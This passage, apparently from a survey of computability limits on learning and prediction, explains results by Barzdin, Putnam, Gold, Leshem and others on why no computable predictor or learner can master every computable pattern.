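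Barzdin's theorem applies only to total strategies, which give an answer on any data. A partial strategy can sometimes do more. No effective list contains all the self-describing functions, but an agent can predict each of them without error after the first value by running the program with that number. On other data, the first value might be the number of C, and the strategy would get stuck at position 27.

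An agent also cannot always combine partial strategies. It can merge two effective lists by alternating between them, so the union of two predictable classes is again predictable. But no partial strategy works for both the self-describing functions and the functions that are 0 from some position on. Every finite string of data begins some function of the second kind, so a strategy for both classes would have to answer on all data. It would then be total, and the self-describing functions would be on an effective list, which is impossible. Zeugmann and Zilles use this argument to show that no learner of a similar kind can handle both classes.

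### When the target can change and when errors must be few

Barzdin's setting assumes that the function is fixed and that the agent predicts its values in order. In online learning, an opponent chooses any position, the agent predicts whether the value there is 0 or 1, and the opponent reveals it. In the most demanding version, the opponent may switch functions during the game, as long as some function in the class agrees with everything revealed so far.

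Whether the opponent must stick to one function matters for the class of functions that output 1 at only finitely many positions. A program can list these functions, so Gold's method succeeds against any fixed one. But every finite record of outputs fits some function in the class, so an opponent who may switch functions can contradict the agent's predictions forever.

Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, determined exactly when total strategies can succeed in this version. An opponent who switches can imitate any function whose values up to each position agree with some member of the class. These functions form the closure of the class. Some total computable strategy makes only finitely many errors against this opponent if and only if an effective list of total functions contains the closure. The same condition determines whether a computable strategy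 that uses random choices can do almost as well as the best function in the class when no function in the class fits the data.

A program may be able to list a class but not its closure. Kalociński and Steifer start from a tree of finite strings. A program can recognise the strings in the tree, but one of the tree's infinite branches is uncomputable. Each function in the class is a string from the tree followed by infinitely many zeros. The opponent follows the uncomputable branch, and the values revealed so far always fit some function in the class. A computable agent must make infinitely many errors on this branch, because otherwise a program could compute the branch from the agent's predictions after its last error. An uncomputable strategy could still succeed by applying Gold's method to a list of the closure, which exists because the tree has only countably many infinite branches.

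Requiring an agent to be computable can also raise the number of errors it must accept. In *On Computable Online Learning*, Hasrati and Ben-David (2023) build a listable class using the halting problem. For each number *e*, the class contains the function that is 1 only at position 3*e*. If program *e* halts when given its own number, the class also contains the function that is 1 only at 3*e* and 3*e* + 1, and the function that is 1 only at 3*e*, 3*e* + 1 and 3*e* + 2.

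Suppose the agent has seen a 1 at position 3*e* and must predict position 3*e* + 1. If program *e* never halts, only the first function is left and the right prediction is 0. If it halts, the agent should predict 1, since predicting 0 would risk two more errors instead of one. An agent that always made the best prediction for the rest of the game would therefore solve the halting problem. A computable agent can still guarantee at most two errors over the whole game, which is the best possible guarantee for this class.

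Hasrati and Ben-David then construct another listable class for which some strategy guarantees at most two errors, but no computable strategy does. Every function in the class is 1 at no more than three positions, so a computable strategy can guarantee at most three errors by predicting 0 except where it has already seen a 1. According to Kalociński and Steifer, work from 2023 and 2024 showed that whenever a listable class has a finite best bound, some computable strategy also has a finite bound, though possibly a larger one.

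### Families of theories that can be listed

In practice, the agent has to choose a list. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) describes a range of suitable families.

| Family | What the theories may do | Why a program can list them |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | Remember which of finitely many states they are in | Each theory is a finite table |
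| Time-bounded | Run for up to *t*(*n*) steps, for one fixed computable *t* | The agent can stop any program at the limit |
| Primitive recursive | Use loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start | The program's text shows that every loop ends |
| Provably total | Run for any length of time, if a fixed sound theory of arithmetic proves that they always halt | The agent can search through all proofs |

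A sound theory proves only true statements, so every program in the last family is total. A and B are finite-state. D would belong to the last family if the chosen theory proved the Collatz conjecture. A version of D that gives up after 1,000 × *n* steps at position *n* and outputs 0 is already primitive recursive.

A predictor can keep its errors low by considering a smaller family of theories, provided the true one is among them. Freivalds and colleagues report that a finite-state machine with *k* states, responding to a stream of inputs from a two-letter alphabet, can be predicted with about *k* log₂ *k* errors in the worst case, and that no strategy can do substantially better. For 64 states that is roughly 384 errors, while exhaustive search gives a bound of the order of 64⁶⁴.

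However, a smaller family of predictors misses some patterns that a larger one can predict. Leshem shows that there is a primitive recursive sequence on which every finite-state predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while a primitive recursive predictor makes no errors.

### A mixture of all primitive recursive predictors

Leshem's main construction, published in July 2026, is a single computable predictor that does almost as well as every primitive recursive predictor on every sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictors it combines, which Leshem calls experts, each give a probability that the next value is 1. An expert that gives probability *q* loses 1 − *q* if the next value is 1 and *q* if it is 0, which is the chance it would be wrong if it guessed 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise.

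The agent starts with one expert and adds the others gradually, so that it runs only finitely many at any time. Expert *e* joins in round *e*(*e* + 1)/2 and has a prior weight of 1/((*e* + 1)(*e* + 2)). These weights sum to 1.

| Expert | Joins in round | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 55 | 1/132 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 1/10,302 |

In each round the agent multiplies each active expert's prior weight by exp(−*ηL*), where *L* is the expert's total loss so far, and averages the experts' predictions using these weights. Errors reduce an expert's weight, but never to zero. For the rounds before an expert joined, the agent counts its own losses as the expert's. The learning rate *η* starts at 1 and falls in steps, roughly as 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds.

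After *N* rounds, once expert *e* has joined, the mixture's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most

*e*(*e* + 1)/2 + √*N* × [ln((*e* + 1)(*e* + 2)) + 0.43].

The first term covers the rounds before the expert joined, each of which can add at most 1 to the extra loss. For expert 10, the bound after a million rounds is about 5,365, or 0.54% of the rounds. After a hundred million rounds, it is 0.05%. The average extra loss per round therefore approaches zero against every expert, although it takes longer for experts far down the list.

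The bound grows with √*N*, whereas the bound for logarithmic loss was constant. The growth comes from how losses are counted, and no choice of weights can avoid it. If the values are fair coin flips, every predictor has an expected loss of *N*/2. But by chance either 0s or 1s will outnumber the other by an amount of order √*N*, so the expert that always predicts the more frequent value will have done better by about that much. Leshem notes that a mixture scored by logarithmic loss would again have a constant bound against each expert.

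Suppose the data follow some primitive recursive pattern, but each value has a 10% chance of being flipped. The mixture's share of errors then approaches 10%, even though it starts with no information about the pattern, and no computable predictor can do better in the long run on a typical sequence of this kind. Leshem adds that trained language models with fixed weights and suitably bounded computation are also primitive recursive predictors, so the mixture eventually competes with each of them. This result holds only in the limit. Every expert halts, but some would take astronomically long, and the theorem sets no practical bound on running time.

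A diagonal argument shows that the mixture, though computable, is not primitive recursive. If it were, one could build a sequence by computing the mixture's prediction in each round, to a fixed precision, and choosing the value to which the mixture assigns lower probability. This sequence would also be primitive recursive, so some expert would predict it perfectly. The mixture would lose at least 1/4 in every round, so its regret against this expert would grow in proportion to *N*, which contradicts the bound.

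The mixture can outperform all its members by the largest possible margin. Leshem constructs a computable sequence in blocks, where block *k* has *k*³ values chosen so that each of the first *k* primitive recursive predictors that answer only 0 or 1 is wrong on about half of them. In the long run, no primitive recursive predictor does better on this sequence than a coin flip, while the average loss of a suitable mixture goes to zero.

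The mixture succeeds here because the experts are carefully ordered. Every second expert on the list is a finite table of the sequence's first values, and for all later blocks the table joins the mixture before the agent reaches the values it is needed for. Each table is primitive recursive but useful only up to its last entry. With a different order, the general bound still holds, but the theorem does not guarantee that the mixture will beat its members on this sequence.

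## Why no computable predictor learns every computable pattern

The predictors in the last section all draw their theories from a list, and every effective list of total functions leaves out some computable function. Barzdin's theorem shows that no total computable strategy can learn every computable pattern, even if it doesn't use a list, because all the patterns it learns can be put on an effective list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given a more direct argument in 1963.

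### Putnam's two demands

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who worked on inductive logic and wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and made two demands of it. The formula must be computable, and on every computable sequence, the probability it gives to the correct next value must eventually rise above one half and stay there.

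A predictor can meet either demand alone. A rule that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability is computable. A mixture of all computable theories learns every computable sequence because its regret against the true theory is bounded, but no program can compute this mixture.

No computable predictor learns every computable pattern. Let P be any computable predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s. We can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the value P considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. P's two probabilities add up to 1, so P never gives the correct next value a probability above one half. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit per value, while a predictor that runs the program for the sequence has zero loss.

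Putnam's original proof assumed less about the predictor. It extends the data with 0s until the predictor gives another 0 a probability above one half, then adds a 1, and repeats. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must eventually give 0 such a probability each time, because any finite data followed by endless 0s form a computable sequence. The construction only requires detecting when a probability has passed one half, so it also works against predictors whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

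### The argument applied to Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession is one of the oldest formulas for prediction. If *k* of the first *n* values were 1s, it gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next value is 1. It predicts the twenty-six zeros well, losing 4.75 bits in total and giving the next 0 a probability of 27/28. Applied to this rule, Putnam's construction produces the following sequence.

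| Position | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Value chosen | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

Turing's first example machine prints the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which a one-line program predicts perfectly. Laplace's rule loses 103 bits on the first hundred values, slightly more than the 100 bits that a rule that always answers one half would lose.

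Applying Laplace's rule separately to the values that follow a 0 and those that follow a 1 gives a predictor that soon learns the alternating sequence. But this predictor is also computable, so the same construction produces a sequence it fails to learn. That sequence is 0, 0, 1, followed by 0, 0, 1, 1 repeated forever.

Better predictors fail on less obvious sequences. Some sequence must also defeat the computable mixture of all primitive recursive predictors, but it cannot be primitive recursive, because the mixture's average loss goes to zero on every primitive recursive sequence. Leshem concludes more generally that no computable predictor can do almost as well as every total computable predictor on every sequence.

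### Carnap's reply and the scientist's method

Carnap rejected the first demand. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. He proposed considering only laws of finite span, in which the probability of a value depends on a fixed number of values just before it. Putnam had already argued that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so any reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well.

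The example also shows how strong the first demand is. Only 78,498 of the first million positions are prime, so if only the prime positions are red, a predictor that never predicts red is wrong less than 8% of the time, and its error rate keeps falling towards zero. It still makes infinitely many errors and never learns the law. Carnap's restriction may be a sensible choice of theories, but a predictor that follows it can't learn every pattern a program can generate.

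Putnam thought that ordinary scientific method could meet both demands. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the first one that agrees with the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually settle on it. This is Gold's method with the list supplied from outside. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so the theorem applies to it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, points out that a mixture of the kind Carnap could accept would succeed just as well if its hypotheses were supplied in the same way. Putnam's argument therefore limits every computable method of prediction, not just Carnap's programme.

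The two demands conflict even more sharply when the hypotheses are sentences in the language of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a common rule for assigning probabilities to such sentences. Under this rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it. Every true sentence of arithmetic then gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, so no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities and no program can compute them. Without the rule, limit computable probabilities are possible. Mercier and colleagues consider these just as useless for finite reasoners, who cannot know at any finite stage how close the current approximation is.

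### Predictors that sometimes give no answer

The short proof assumes that the predictor always answers. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* explains that a program that may run forever on some data can't learn every computable sequence either. If it could, we could construct a computable sequence on which it keeps making errors. We would search through possible continuations of the data until the program makes a prediction, add that continuation followed by the opposite of the prediction, and repeat. Each search would succeed because a program that learns every computable sequence must eventually make a prediction when the data is followed by endless 0s.

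However, Podnieks showed in 1975 that a partial program can have an error rate that tends to zero on every computable sequence. Given the first *n* values, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ *n* in parallel until one reproduces all *n* values and outputs a next one, which it uses as its prediction. Each error eliminates a program, so there are at most about log₂ *n* errors in the first *n* predictions. If program 10 generates the data, the predictor answers at every position from about the thousandth on. Over the first million positions, it gives a wrong answer or no answer at most about 1,044 times, or 0.1%.

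A program that tries to generate the opposite of each of these predictions must eventually stop producing output. If it produced output forever, it would generate a computable sequence on which the predictor was always wrong, which contradicts the bound on errors. Podnieks's predictor avoids the diagonal argument in the same way as the list of all programs does, and it has the same drawback, since it may search forever on data that no program generates.

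Belot shows that a predictor with computable probabilities can imitate this program. It gives each value a probability of one half and, if the program answers after *k* steps, raises the probability of that answer by 10⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. On every computable sequence, it favours the correct value at almost all positions. But it never gives any value a probability above 0.51, so its loss is at least 0.97 bits per prediction. According to Belot, a computable predictor that becomes confident in its correct predictions can learn no more than total programs can.

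### How complex a strong predictor must be

For a total predictor that outputs a single value, the defeating sequence is at most some constant *c* more complex than the predictor. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few fixed instructions that run it and reverse each prediction.

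A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have complexity at least *n* − *c*. If its complexity were lower, its defeating sequence would have complexity below *n*, and the predictor would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s.

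Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above *n* is enough. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that generate infinite sequences. A predictor that stores *h* alternates among all programs of up to *n* bits until *h* of them have reached the next position, then uses one that fits the data, without having to wait for the others. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits.

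*h* is hard to find. If the only programs were A, B, C and D, *h* would be 3 if the Collatz conjecture is true and 2 if it is false. An agent that wrongly used 3 would wait forever at the first position where D fails. The extra complexity of a strong predictor is thus information about which programs keep going, and the agent cannot in general compute that information.

A formal system that proves only true statements cannot prove, for large *n*, that a specific predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Suppose a program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some predictor does this, and outputs the predictor if it finds one. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe the formal system and only about log₂ *n* more to specify *n*. If it succeeded for a large *n*, it would be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, so the system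 contains no such proof. Legg puts the threshold for *n* at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language. One of the finitely many possible values of *h* still gives a predictor that works, but the system cannot prove which one.

### Calibration

Calibration is a weaker goal than learning the pattern. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In 1985 the statistician David Oakes argued that no forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. Philip Dawid, in a comment on Oakes, concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction.

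A small variation on Putnam's construction proves that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. Any computable forecasting rule fails on the sequence in which the event happens exactly when the rule's forecast is below one half. This sequence is computable because the rule is, and it makes every forecast below one half too low and all the others too high.

Whether a predictor counts as calibrated depends on how finely its forecasts are grouped. On 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the forecasts of Laplace's rule approach one half, and half of the values are 1s, so the rule passes a check that groups all forecasts near one half. It fails a finer check, because a 0 follows every forecast of exactly one half and a 1 follows every forecast just below it. Dawid proposed a stricter standard, on which forecasts must also be calibrated on every subsequence that a program can select in advance. Laplace's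 rule fails this standard badly on the even positions, where its forecasts approach one half but the values are all the same.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, to any desired precision, by choosing forecasts at random. The opponent may know how likely the forecaster is to choose each forecast, but must fix the next value before the forecaster chooses.

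A simpler method, which Foster published in 1999, shows why this works. The forecaster divides the possible forecasts into ten ranges, 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and records how often the event has happened after forecasts in each. If a range is unused, or its recorded frequency lies within it, the forecaster uses that range. Otherwise the frequency must be too high for the lowest range and too low for the highest, so two neighbouring ranges must exist where it is too high for the lower one and too low for the upper one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random. If the event happens, picking the upper range improves its record, while picking the lower one worsens its record. If the event does not happen, the reverse is true. With the right odds of picking each range, the two effects cancel on average, whatever the opponent does. After a million rounds, the expected excess or shortfall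 of events in any one range is at most about 1,000.

The random choices must be unpredictable to the opponent. If a program generates them, the opponent can run the same program, and Oakes's result applies again.

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. On the alternating sequence, one who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the next value. Randomising does not help because, as Legg notes, a program can estimate how likely a randomising predictor is to output each value and choose the less likely one, so that the predictor does no better than guessing. Foster and Vohra's result answers Oakes, but it does not affect Putnam's argument.

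### Whether nature is an adversary

For every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it fails, and the sequence may be different for each predictor. Every computable sequence also has a computable predictor that is always right about it. The theorem does not depend on the data being generated from the agent's program to contradict its predictions. Its practical importance depends on how likely the agent is to encounter a sequence on which its own predictor fails.

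For weak predictors that is quite likely, since alternating values are common even without an adversary. For strong ones, the defeating sequences can be very slow to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*-th value some program computes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all but finitely many *n*. Any program for this predictor's defeating sequence must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many *n*, and 2¹⁰⁰ is already about 1.3 × 10³⁰. But the predictor itself may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its prediction at position 100. A predictor fast enough to use has a defeating sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute than its predictions, so the slowness of defeating sequences protects a practical agent much less.

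Computable predictors can do better when the data come from a random source. Leshem considers computable sources that are stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that their statistics do not change over time and that one long run reveals them. On typical data from any such source, a computable predictor reaches the lowest error rate possible for someone who knows the source and its entire past. A standard method that predicts from what followed earlier occurrences of the latest values achieves this, and it is primitive recursive. This is consistent with Putnam's theorem because a sequence that defeats a predictor need not be typical of any such source.

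Belot uses a different notion of typicality, which gives a less favourable result. Two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a finite string, and the second player tries to keep the sequence out of a given class. If that class contains the computable sequences on which a total predictor does better than chance, the second player has a computable winning strategy. On each turn, the second player adds values that contradict the predictor until its success rate falls below one third. After 1,000 correct predictions in a row, just over 2,000 such values are enough. In this sense, any one total predictor can handle only a small part of the computable sequences. This result measures how easily someone adding to the data could make the predictor fail, not how likely that is to happen.

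Both results assume that the data, or at least their source, are computable. In a 1985 comment on Dawid's work, quoted by Sterkenburg, the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature is not known to be "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". If nature is not computable, no computable predictor can be right about every value from some point on, and even the uncomputable mixture has no general guarantee of success.

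## Choosing a theory when some candidates may never answer

If a program generates the agent's data, the agent may want to find that program as well as predict the next value. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, treat such a program as a complete explanation of a phenomenon, because it gives the result of every possible experiment. After each new value, the agent names a program as its current theory. It succeeds if it identifies the true function in the limit, which means that it eventually settles on one program that computes the function.

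The agent can name a program without running it, so it no longer needs an output before each deadline. But to choose between theories, it has to run them and compare their outputs with the data.

### Waiting or switching

Suppose the agent has seen twenty-seven zeros and has narrowed its theories to C and D. It runs both on input 27. After 100 steps, neither has produced an output. D will output 0 at step 111, and C will run forever.

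An agent that drops any theory still running after 100 steps gives up on D eleven steps too early. If the Collatz conjecture is true, the agent has rejected a correct theory of the all-zero sequence. An agent that waits for every theory to answer keeps D but waits forever for C. A search through the list of all programs for the first theory that fits therefore stalls if C comes before the true program.

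Zeugmann and Zilles describe a learner whose current theory is still running on the newest position when a parallel search finds another program that fits all the data. The learner still does not know whether to switch. Switching would be a mistake if the current theory is true and the new one false, but the learner should switch if the current theory will never halt.

The agent can allow more steps at later positions, for example *n*² steps at position *n*. D then has 729 steps at position 27, which is enough. But Barzdin and Freivalds's theorem on time bounds shows that, for any computable schedule, one effective list can include every function that some program computes on time at all but finitely many positions. The agent is therefore again limited to a list that leaves out some total functions. It could also estimate from experience how likely a long run is to end, but such estimates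 are sometimes wrong.

The dilemma disappears if the agent knows that the true program is one of a fixed, finite set of candidates. Zeugmann and Zilles present a method by Rolf Wiehagen in which the agent names a merged program that alternates between running the remaining candidates and outputs whichever answer comes first. If the candidates are C and D and the true one is D, the merged program outputs 0 at position 27 as soon as D does, and the agent never has to find out whether C will halt. The agent removes a candidate only when it sees that candidate output a wrong value. Candidates that never answer don't stop the merged program from answering, and there can be only finitely many removals, so the agent settles on a correct merged program.

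A learner can therefore learn any total computable function if it has an upper bound on the true program's position in the list of all programs. But it can't get this bound from the data, because whatever bound it picks, any finite data also fit functions whose programs all come after that bound.

### Why no learner finds every total function

Gold proved in 1967 that, without such extra information, no computable learner identifies every total computable function in the limit. Suppose a learner L could do it, and take any finite string of data. If the string continues with endless 0s or with endless 1s, L must change its current theory in at least one of these cases, because one program cannot compute both sequences. We try longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s until one makes L change its theory, then add that run to the data and repeat. Every search ends, so a program can generate the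 resulting infinite sequence. But L changes its theory infinitely often on this sequence, so L fails to identify a computable function.

For example, let L expect the latest value to repeat forever, and let it keep its theory for as long as the theory fits. L identifies every sequence that is constant from some point on. After a 0, more 0s leave its theory unchanged but a single 1 changes it, and after that a single 0 changes it again. The construction therefore gives the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …

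The proof assumes, without loss of generality, that L always outputs a theory. Gold showed that we can replace any learner with one that always does. The new learner repeats the latest theory that the original has had time to compute, so it settles on the same program, only later. Partial learners therefore have no advantage over total ones for identification in the limit, although partial predictors can outperform total ones, as we saw with the self-describing functions.

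We might also count an agent as successful even if it never stops changing its theory, provided that from some point on every program it names is correct. Zeugmann and Zilles report that this lets learners handle many more classes of functions, but still not all total functions at once. If we treat the current theory's output for the next position as the prediction, the construction that defeats predictors that sometimes give no answer also works here, and makes infinitely many of the learner's theories wrong.

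A team of learners that succeeds when at least one member does can learn more than a single learner. For example, two learners can cover both the self-describing functions and the functions that are 0 from some position on, which no single learner can. But Carl Smith proved in 1982 that no finite team can cover all total computable functions.

Leo Harrington found that one computable learner can handle all of them if its theories may keep changing and each may be wrong at finitely many positions. Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues give a short proof in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*. They start from a learner with a halting oracle, which can name the first program that halts with the right value at every position so far. The computable learner names a program that imitates this oracle learner. At position *s*, the imitation treats a program as halting only if it halts within *s* steps,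 and the named program then runs the theory the imitation selects. Once there are enough data, the imitation selects a correct theory at every sufficiently large *s*. But the named program may still be wrong at the next position, so this learner is of little use for prediction.

Jain and Stephan, in *Consistent Partial Identification*, study another weak goal that a computable learner can reach for every total computable function. The learner must name one correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often. It can do this by naming a program again each time the program reproduces one more value. C would come up at most twenty-six times on the all-zero sequence. The learner needs a list on which each function appears only once, which a program can produce. Otherwise, A and D might both recur forever. The agent still cannot tell, at any particular time, which of its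 theories will keep coming back.

### The cost of always fitting the data

It seems reasonable to require that the agent's current theory reproduce all the data so far, since a theory that doesn't is wrong about a value the agent already knows. Zeugmann and Zilles point out that a theory can misfit the data in two ways, by giving a wrong value or by giving none. The agent can detect a wrong value by running the program, but to recognise that a value is missing, it may have to decide whether the program halts.

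Learners that meet this requirement, called consistency, can identify fewer classes of functions. Zeugmann and Zilles prove this with a class in which each function has a last value above 1, and that value is the number of a program that computes the whole function. If 812 is the last such value in the sequence 0, 57, 1, 812, 0, 1, 1, …, then program 812 computes the entire sequence. A learner succeeds by always naming the latest value above 1, without running any programs. Just before 812 appears, it names program 57, which may contradict the data or never answer.

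No consistent learner can identify this class. Every finite string of data begins some function in the class, so the learner's theory must fit whatever data it receives. Its theory after another 0 must differ from its theory after another 1, because the two give different values at the new position, so at least one of them differs from its current theory. We can write a program that first outputs its own number, and then always outputs a 0 or 1 that makes the learner change its theory. The program's function is in the class, but the learner never settles on a theory of it.

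According to Belot, Barzdin (1971) and Blum and Blum (1975) found that some computable learners can do more than any computable learner that goes through a list of theories. Wiehagen extended this limit to all consistent learners in 1976. In 1977 Peter Kugel noted that consistent learners can do even less if they also never abandon a theory until the data refute it.

How much a consistency requirement limits what an agent can learn depends on where the agent must be consistent. Jain and Stephan distinguish three versions of the requirement, and Zeugmann and Zilles give classes that can be learned under one version but not another.

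| Requirement | A class within reach |
|---|---|
| Fit any data that come from the class; elsewhere the learner may never answer | Functions for which exactly one of the first two values is the number of a correct program |
| Always answer, and fit any data that come from the class | Self-describing functions |
| Fit all data, whatever their source | Running times of total programs |

A learner that meets only the requirement in the top row can run the two programs named by the first two values until one has reproduced all the data. This search always ends on data from the class, but on other data both programs may run forever without answering, and then the learner never answers either. No learner that always answers can identify this class consistently. Similarly, no learner that fits all data can identify the self-describing functions.

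When the data are running times, the agent knows how long to run each candidate. Suppose it observes how many times D applies the Collatz rule, which is once at position 2, seven times at position 3 and 111 times at position 27. To check whether a program takes exactly 111 steps on input 27, the agent runs it for 111 steps and can reject it if it is still running, as C is. The agent can therefore search the list of all programs for the first that fits without ever getting stuck, even though no effective list of total functions contains all these running times.

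Blum and Blum showed that this pattern holds generally for learners that must fit all data, in whatever order the data arrive. Such learners can identify a class if and only if some computable function, given a position and the value there, bounds the running time of a correct program at all but finitely many positions. When the data are 0s and 1s, letting the bound depend on the value doesn't help, because the agent can compute the bounds for both values and use the larger one. The bound then depends only on the position, and the class fits on an effective list.

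Case and colleagues examine a different requirement, inspired by Karl Popper's principle that scientific theories should be refutable. Data eventually refute any wrong program that is total, meaning that it halts on every input, but they may never refute a wrong program that runs forever on some inputs. A learner that may propose only total programs, whatever data it receives, can succeed on a class of functions exactly when some computable list of total programs covers every function in the class.

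Many of the separating classes are contrived, since the values of each function encode the number of a program that computes it, and a learner can use this only if it knows the numbering. These classes prove that requiring consistency can exclude solvable problems, but not that the requirement does much harm on ordinary data. An agent whose theories come from an effective list of total functions can always fit the data without losing the ability to solve any problem.

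### The price of Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent updates the probabilities of its theories by conditioning on the data, and these probabilities change in the same way as the weights in a mixture. If each theory predicts one definite sequence, a theory that starts out twice as probable as another stays twice as probable while both survive. The most probable theory is therefore always the first survivor on a list ordered by prior probability. Belot, citing a 1993 paper by Cory Juhl, concludes that Bayesian identification is essentially a form of learning by enumeration, with the same limits. If C is among the theories, the agent also faces a halting question, because it must know whether C outputs 0 at position 27 to update C's probability.

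Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988) prove a related result in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*. A mechanical, or computable, learner is one that a Turing machine can simulate. A Bayesian learner changes its hypotheses by using Bayes's theorem to update their probabilities on the accumulated evidence. They construct an inference problem that no computable Bayesian learner solves, although some computable non-Bayesian learner and some uncomputable Bayesian learner do.

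Bayesian updating is computable on this problem, since Osherson and colleagues show that some computable learner behaves as a Bayesian on it. A computable agent can therefore follow Bayes's rule here or find the answer, but it can't do both. The theorem shows only that such a problem exists, so it gives no reason to expect Bayesian agents to do worse on most problems.

Martin and Osherson (1995) reach a similar conclusion about coin tosses in *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*. The learner must discover, with probability 1, whether an infinite sequence of heads and tails belongs to a given set. An uncomputable learner can succeed by calculating, after each toss, the conditional probability that the sequence belongs to the set. Martin and Osherson show that a computable learner should not always use this method.

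In prediction, Belot shows that a computable Bayesian agent can succeed on any class that some computable predictor can, but it may have to predict with little confidence and ignore things it knows. The Bayesian agent that imitates Podnieks's predictor never gives a prediction a probability above 0.51, so it gives every individual infinite sequence probability zero. Since there are only countably many computable sequences, it also gives the whole set of them probability zero, even though it may know that its data are computable.

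### How strong an oracle a learner needs

Oracles let us measure how far out of reach it is to learn all total functions. Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that identifying every total computable function in the limit is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a program is total. No program can do the latter, as shown earlier with the program *r*. It is equally hard to watch the values of a total computable function and decide in the limit whether infinitely many of them are nonzero.

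One half of the equivalence is easy to see. Suppose the agent had a device whose guesses about whether a program is total always settled on the right answer. To check a program against the data, the agent would run it while watching the device's guesses. Either the program would answer or the device would guess "not total", so the agent would never wait forever, even for C. At each stage, the agent would name the first program that fits the data and that the device currently classifies as total. Programs listed before a correct one would drop out once the guesses about them settled on "not total" or the data refuted them.

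Adleman and Blum also showed that the oracles strong enough are the "high" ones. In Jain and Stephan's description, an oracle is high if a program that uses it can compute a function *m* that eventually exceeds every total computable function. *Omniscient Oracles*, a textbook section on this result, calls the proof that no weaker oracle is enough "quite involved".

A high oracle is enough because the agent can use *m* to decide how long to wait. At stage *n* the agent guesses that a program is total if it halts on each of the first *n* inputs within *m*(*n*) steps. If the program is total, the longest of these running times is a computable function of *n*, so *m*(*n*) eventually exceeds it and the guess stays at "total". For C, the guess is "not total" from stage 27 on. No computable schedule *t* could replace *m*, because *t* + 1 is also computable and is always larger than *t*.

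The halting oracle is high, but Adleman and Blum show that the learning problem is strictly easier than the halting problem, so a weaker oracle can be enough. Learning is easier even though totality is harder to decide than halting, because the learner only has to be right in the limit. For any given total program, *m* may be too small at finitely many stages, and the agent cannot tell which ones. The learner can still succeed because it may name finitely many wrong theories, whereas a test for halting must be right every time. Zeugmann and Zilles add that if the function to be learned may be partial, the problem becomes exactly as hard as halting.

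The number of questions the agent may ask the oracle also matters. The learner with a halting oracle never stops asking questions, because it has to check its theory against each new value. Fortnow and colleagues show that finitely many questions per function would not be enough for it. To learn with finitely many, the agent needs an oracle that can decide totality, either alone or combined with a halting oracle. No oracle is enough if the number of questions has a fixed limit. Ten yes-or-no questions, for instance, have 1,024 possible series of answers. If ten questions were enough, a team of 1,024 computable learners could each assume a different series, and one of them would succeed on any given function, which contradicts Smith's theorem about teams.

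A halting oracle does not help if the agent may name only total programs. Fortnow and colleagues show that such an agent can do equally well by guessing the oracle's answers. The agent builds its guesses into the program it names, with an instruction to output 0 if one turns out to be wrong. The program halts either way, so it is total.

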